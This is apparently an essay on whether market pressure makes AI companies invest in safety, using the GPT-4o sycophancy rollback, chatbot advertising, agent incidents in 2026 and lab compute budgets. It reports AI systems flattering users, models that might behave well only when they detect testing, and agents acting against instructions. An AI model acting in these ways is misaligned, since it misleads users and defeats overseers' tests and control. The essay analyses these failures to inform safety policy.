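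The two also discussed an example that shows their disagreement more clearly. Christiano was working on ways to detect when a model behaves normally for abnormal reasons. He worried that a model might output what a human would say instead of what is true, or that it might detect when it is being tested and behave differently the rest of the time. Neither is a pressing problem for self-driving cars, because engineers can check whether a car detected a pedestrian, and the car doesn't drive differently when it is being tested. Casper replied that every misaligned model has some inputs that make it behave badly, and that a tool for finding them should also work on cars.

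Casper's reply is persuasive for failures that testers can reproduce. It is weaker for a model that can tell a test from real use, because testers may never produce the conditions under which the model misbehaves. Ordinary recommenders give researchers little practice with this problem. An A/B test measures a feed in real use, on real users, and the feed can pass without behaving better than usual. Its main fault is that it openly optimizes the wrong objective, so lessons from recommenders should apply best to other systems that do the same.

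### The update that users liked

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, is such a case. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains a model by having it write answers, rating them with several reward signals, and making highly rated answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their weights shape the model's behaviour, much as the weights in a ranking score shape a feed.

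For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

Suppose a user describes a rash plan to leave a job. In this invented example, a candid answer scores 0.80 on the main signal and gets a thumbs-up from 50% of users. A flattering answer scores 0.70 and gets a thumbs-up from 75%. The candid answer wins on the main signal alone. If OpenAI adds the thumbs-up rate with a weight of 0.5, the totals become

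candid: 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 1.050

flattering: 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.075

and training favours flattery. The order flips once the weight passes 0.4.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Offline tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, but had no test for it in the launch process. Managers had to weigh the good test results against a few people's unease, and they decided to launch.

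OpenAI finished launching an update to GPT‑4o on Friday, 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded on Sunday night by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

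OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when nobody can measure them precisely and the A/B test looks good. Meta's revenue guardrail, by contrast, limited how much revenue a safety team's work could cost. OpenAI also began adding tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to experts' impressions, and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It did not say in its announcement how much usage it would give up for safety.

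The episode supports Critch on one point. In April 2025, a serious alignment failure embarrassed the company, which fixed it within days without an order from a regulator. But the company probably acted so quickly because the flattery was blatant. An assistant that agreed with people only slightly too often could do well in the same A/B test and cause no outcry, so commercial pressure may still reward this milder fault. Some users would make worse decisions, but few would trace them to the assistant, and many would rate it highly.

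### Engagement and advertising in chatbots

Later reporting suggests that return visits influence the design of chatbots as well as feeds. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that people in OpenAI's test were more likely to return daily to the version that turned out to be sycophantic. It also reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and circulated a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A target like this puts staff in the same position as the feed teams described earlier, even though a firm can want both safety and growth.

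OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. It said that advertisements would not influence answers and that it did not optimise for time spent. A firm's incentive to optimise for time spent depends partly on what an answer costs to produce. Suppose an extra hour of chatting costs the firm 15 cents in computing and has no effect on whether the user stays. If the firm charges a flat subscription and shows no advertisements, it loses 15 cents. If it shows ten advertisements an hour at Facebook's 2022 US price, it earns about 7 cents and still loses about 8. If it shows 40 an hour, as in the earlier example of a feed, it gains about 12.

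High computing costs may therefore have protected chatbot users from some of the pressure that shaped feeds. That protection should weaken as computing gets cheaper and advertising grows. Critch's argument applies here too, since advertisers would pay for an assistant that understands people well enough to sell to them, regardless of what those people would prefer on reflection.

### Failures that customers notice

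Whether commercial pressure leads firms to spend money on safety depends more on who notices a failure than on how advanced the AI is. Customers who notice an assistant's failure soon enough to blame the product can complain or leave, which gives the firm a reason to fix the fault. The firm has much less reason if the failure is rare, delayed or hidden, or if someone else bears the harm.

A hypothetical firm has an AI agent that carries out 100 million tasks a year. One fault spoils one task in 100 and costs the customer $5 each time. Another causes $1 million of damage to a third party once in 10 million tasks. The firm loses $2 in future profit whenever a customer notices a failure, and it could halve the rate of either fault.

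| | Common fault | Rare harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a year | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Failures prevented by halving the rate | 500,000 | 5 |
| Harm prevented | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Share that customers notice | 80% | 10% |
| Profit saved | $800,000 | $1 |

Fixing the rare fault does twice as much good, but customers give the firm almost no reason to fix it. Liability could change that. If outsiders had a 20% chance of recovering their full losses in court, the firm would expect to save another $1 million by preventing the five failures.

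Companies can have a commercial incentive to prevent even rare failures. Passengers cannot judge how likely an aircraft is to crash, yet airlines spend heavily on preventing crashes because the public hears about each one, investigators establish the cause, and regulators can ground the fleet. These conditions may not hold for advanced AI. Its worst failures could also cause more damage than a firm could pay for. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage would bear at most a tenth of the loss.

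The failures that safety researchers discuss fall at different points on this scale.

| Failure | Who would notice | Commercial pressure to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant flatters people blatantly | Users, within days | Strong |
| An agent often fails at its task | The customer, almost at once | Strong |
| An assistant agrees slightly too often | Few users, and many like it | Weak, and may favour the fault |
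| Thieves copy a model | The firm, though perhaps late | Moderate, because the firm loses valuable property |
| An agent takes unauthorised action against an outsider | The victim, if anyone traces it | Mostly after an incident becomes public |
| A model behaves well only when it detects a test | Possibly nobody until it does serious harm | Very weak |
| Several firms' systems cause harm together | Many people, but they cannot say whose fault it is | Very weak |

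A failure can move between rows. For example, interpretability tools might let a large customer check whether a model behaves differently during tests, and refuse to buy it if it does. This is one reason to take Critch's high score for interpretability seriously. It also gives some support to Casper's view, since tools that firms build to find ordinary faults could expose hidden ones too. But firms have no commercial reason to keep improving these tools once customers stop complaining.

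### What happened after agents disobeyed

In the summer of 2026, more alarming failures became public. AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had taken real-world actions against their instructions. Anthropic said its Mythos 5 model had shown "motivated reasoning" and held on to an initial belief that it was in a simulated environment, according to Fortune (2026).

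OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing use (Constantin, 2026, in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Anthropic saw no need to pause at that point, in mid-August, but by the beginning of September it had also paused training. By then, both companies had asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, to review the incidents. An AI commentator who posts as Roon wrote that next time the companies should act before any "absurd loss of control events".

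The 20% is an unusually concrete figure for the alignment tax, which is what a developer gives up in performance, money or time to make a system aligned. If the overhead applied to everything OpenAI did with a fixed amount of computing power, the company could do only 1 / 1.2 = 83% as much other work. OpenAI's spending on computing has been roughly tripling each year, by an estimate from the research group Epoch AI. At that rate a 20% increase takes

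log 1.2 / log 3 = 0.17 years

or about two months. A rival that skipped the monitoring could gain something like two months on OpenAI, in an industry where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

OpenAI accepted this cost once the danger was visible. Part of the spending also serves ordinary business purposes, because an agent that ignores instructions could damage its owner's systems or a customer's. The episode therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would accept a similar cost to prevent a failure that had never happened and that no customer feared.

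### How much do laboratories spend on safety?

Companies have published very little about this. One exception is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which covers how the company divides its computing power. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) that safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, and AI-driven research took about 12%.

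To convert the 6% into dollars, we need to know how much Anthropic spends on computing. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that paid for serving customers. The possible range below assumes that the July share held for the whole quarter.

| Share of computing spent on research and development | Safety computing per quarter | Per year |
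|---|---|---|
| 25% | $150 million | $600 million |
| 50% | $300 million | $1.2 billion |
| 100% (upper limit) | $600 million | $2.4 billion |

Even the lowest row is 60 times the $10 million a year that 80,000 Hours once estimated for the whole field. Commercial success has brought a great deal of money to work that Anthropic counts as safety. But the figure covers one week at one company that advertises its concern for safety, and it leaves out salaries. "Safety" can include work that customers would pay for, such as stopping a model from inventing facts, and work they would never notice. A published split between the two would be much better evidence about incentives than the total is.

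Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if companies coordinate on slowing down. This is reasonable if competition limits how much computing power each firm diverts from products and from research on making its models more capable.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models where extra computing power for safety should come from. A laboratory divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe but limits how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities can be delayed. Taking computing power from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time before each advance but makes customers wait longer for better models and prolongs the dangerous period.

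In Gan's main case, moving computing from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research. The percentages depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. The model is more useful for showing the tradeoff, in which customers get slower or scarcer service now in return for a safety benefit they share with everyone else. A firm that did this alone could therefore lose customers to a rival.

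### A delay that no customer ordered

Anthropic's stock market prospectus, made public in October 2026, gave little sign that the company would accept such a disadvantage. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic as playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By this reading, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so a shortage of cash was not the reason. It told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to improve its own AI. A prospectus is a poor guide to a company's private intentions, because it has to attract investors and protect the company from lawsuits, but it creates expectations that managers then have to meet.

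A month later, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic did slow down a little by itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

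Customer demand does not seem to explain this spending, since customers would presumably have preferred the better model sooner. The motive could still be partly commercial, because thieves who copied the model would take one of the company's most valuable assets. Outsiders also cannot easily tell what the delay cost. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a sham pause.

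The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much a six-week delay in starting Anthropic's big training run would slow down dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of two to three days but notes that the model probably underestimates the effect slightly. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and improving existing models while they wait.

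Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's experiments. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. If this practice lasted for as long as AI was speeding up its own development, Lifland's group estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests writing into law, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of wide ranges.

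The two to three days measure only how much time the pause gives everybody else. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop a theft or find a serious flaw in its next model, the pause could be far more valuable than that. The public would hardly see this benefit, because it would never learn of a disaster that did not happen, so customers could not reward the company for it even if they wanted to.

### Can rivals copy good behaviour?

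*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes market pressure that comes from job candidates and does not depend on customers noticing failures. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei, its chief executive, asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead to make choices that fit its mission.

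The mechanism is plausible, because the best AI researchers are scarce and can choose their employers. It resembles the pressure on Facebook in 2020, when employees lost faith in the company and fewer intended to stay. But the evidence that it works well is Amodei's own account of his company's success. Candidates can also judge only the practices they know about. Unless outsiders can check how much computing power a firm gives its safety team, the firm might match a rival's published safety policy to attract candidates and still give the team too little.

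Rivals also lose much less by copying a publication or a testing method than by copying a delay. Adopting a published safety technique may improve a rival's product, while matching a six-week pause sets it back six weeks. Industry insiders interviewed for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) said the race for dominance may be impossible to reconcile with safety. That is too sweeping, since OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training when their agents misbehaved in the summer incidents, although each had a visible failure to explain.

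Amodei now wants the US government to require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Such a law would protect a careful company from less careful American rivals. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore thinks it would probably need an international agreement.
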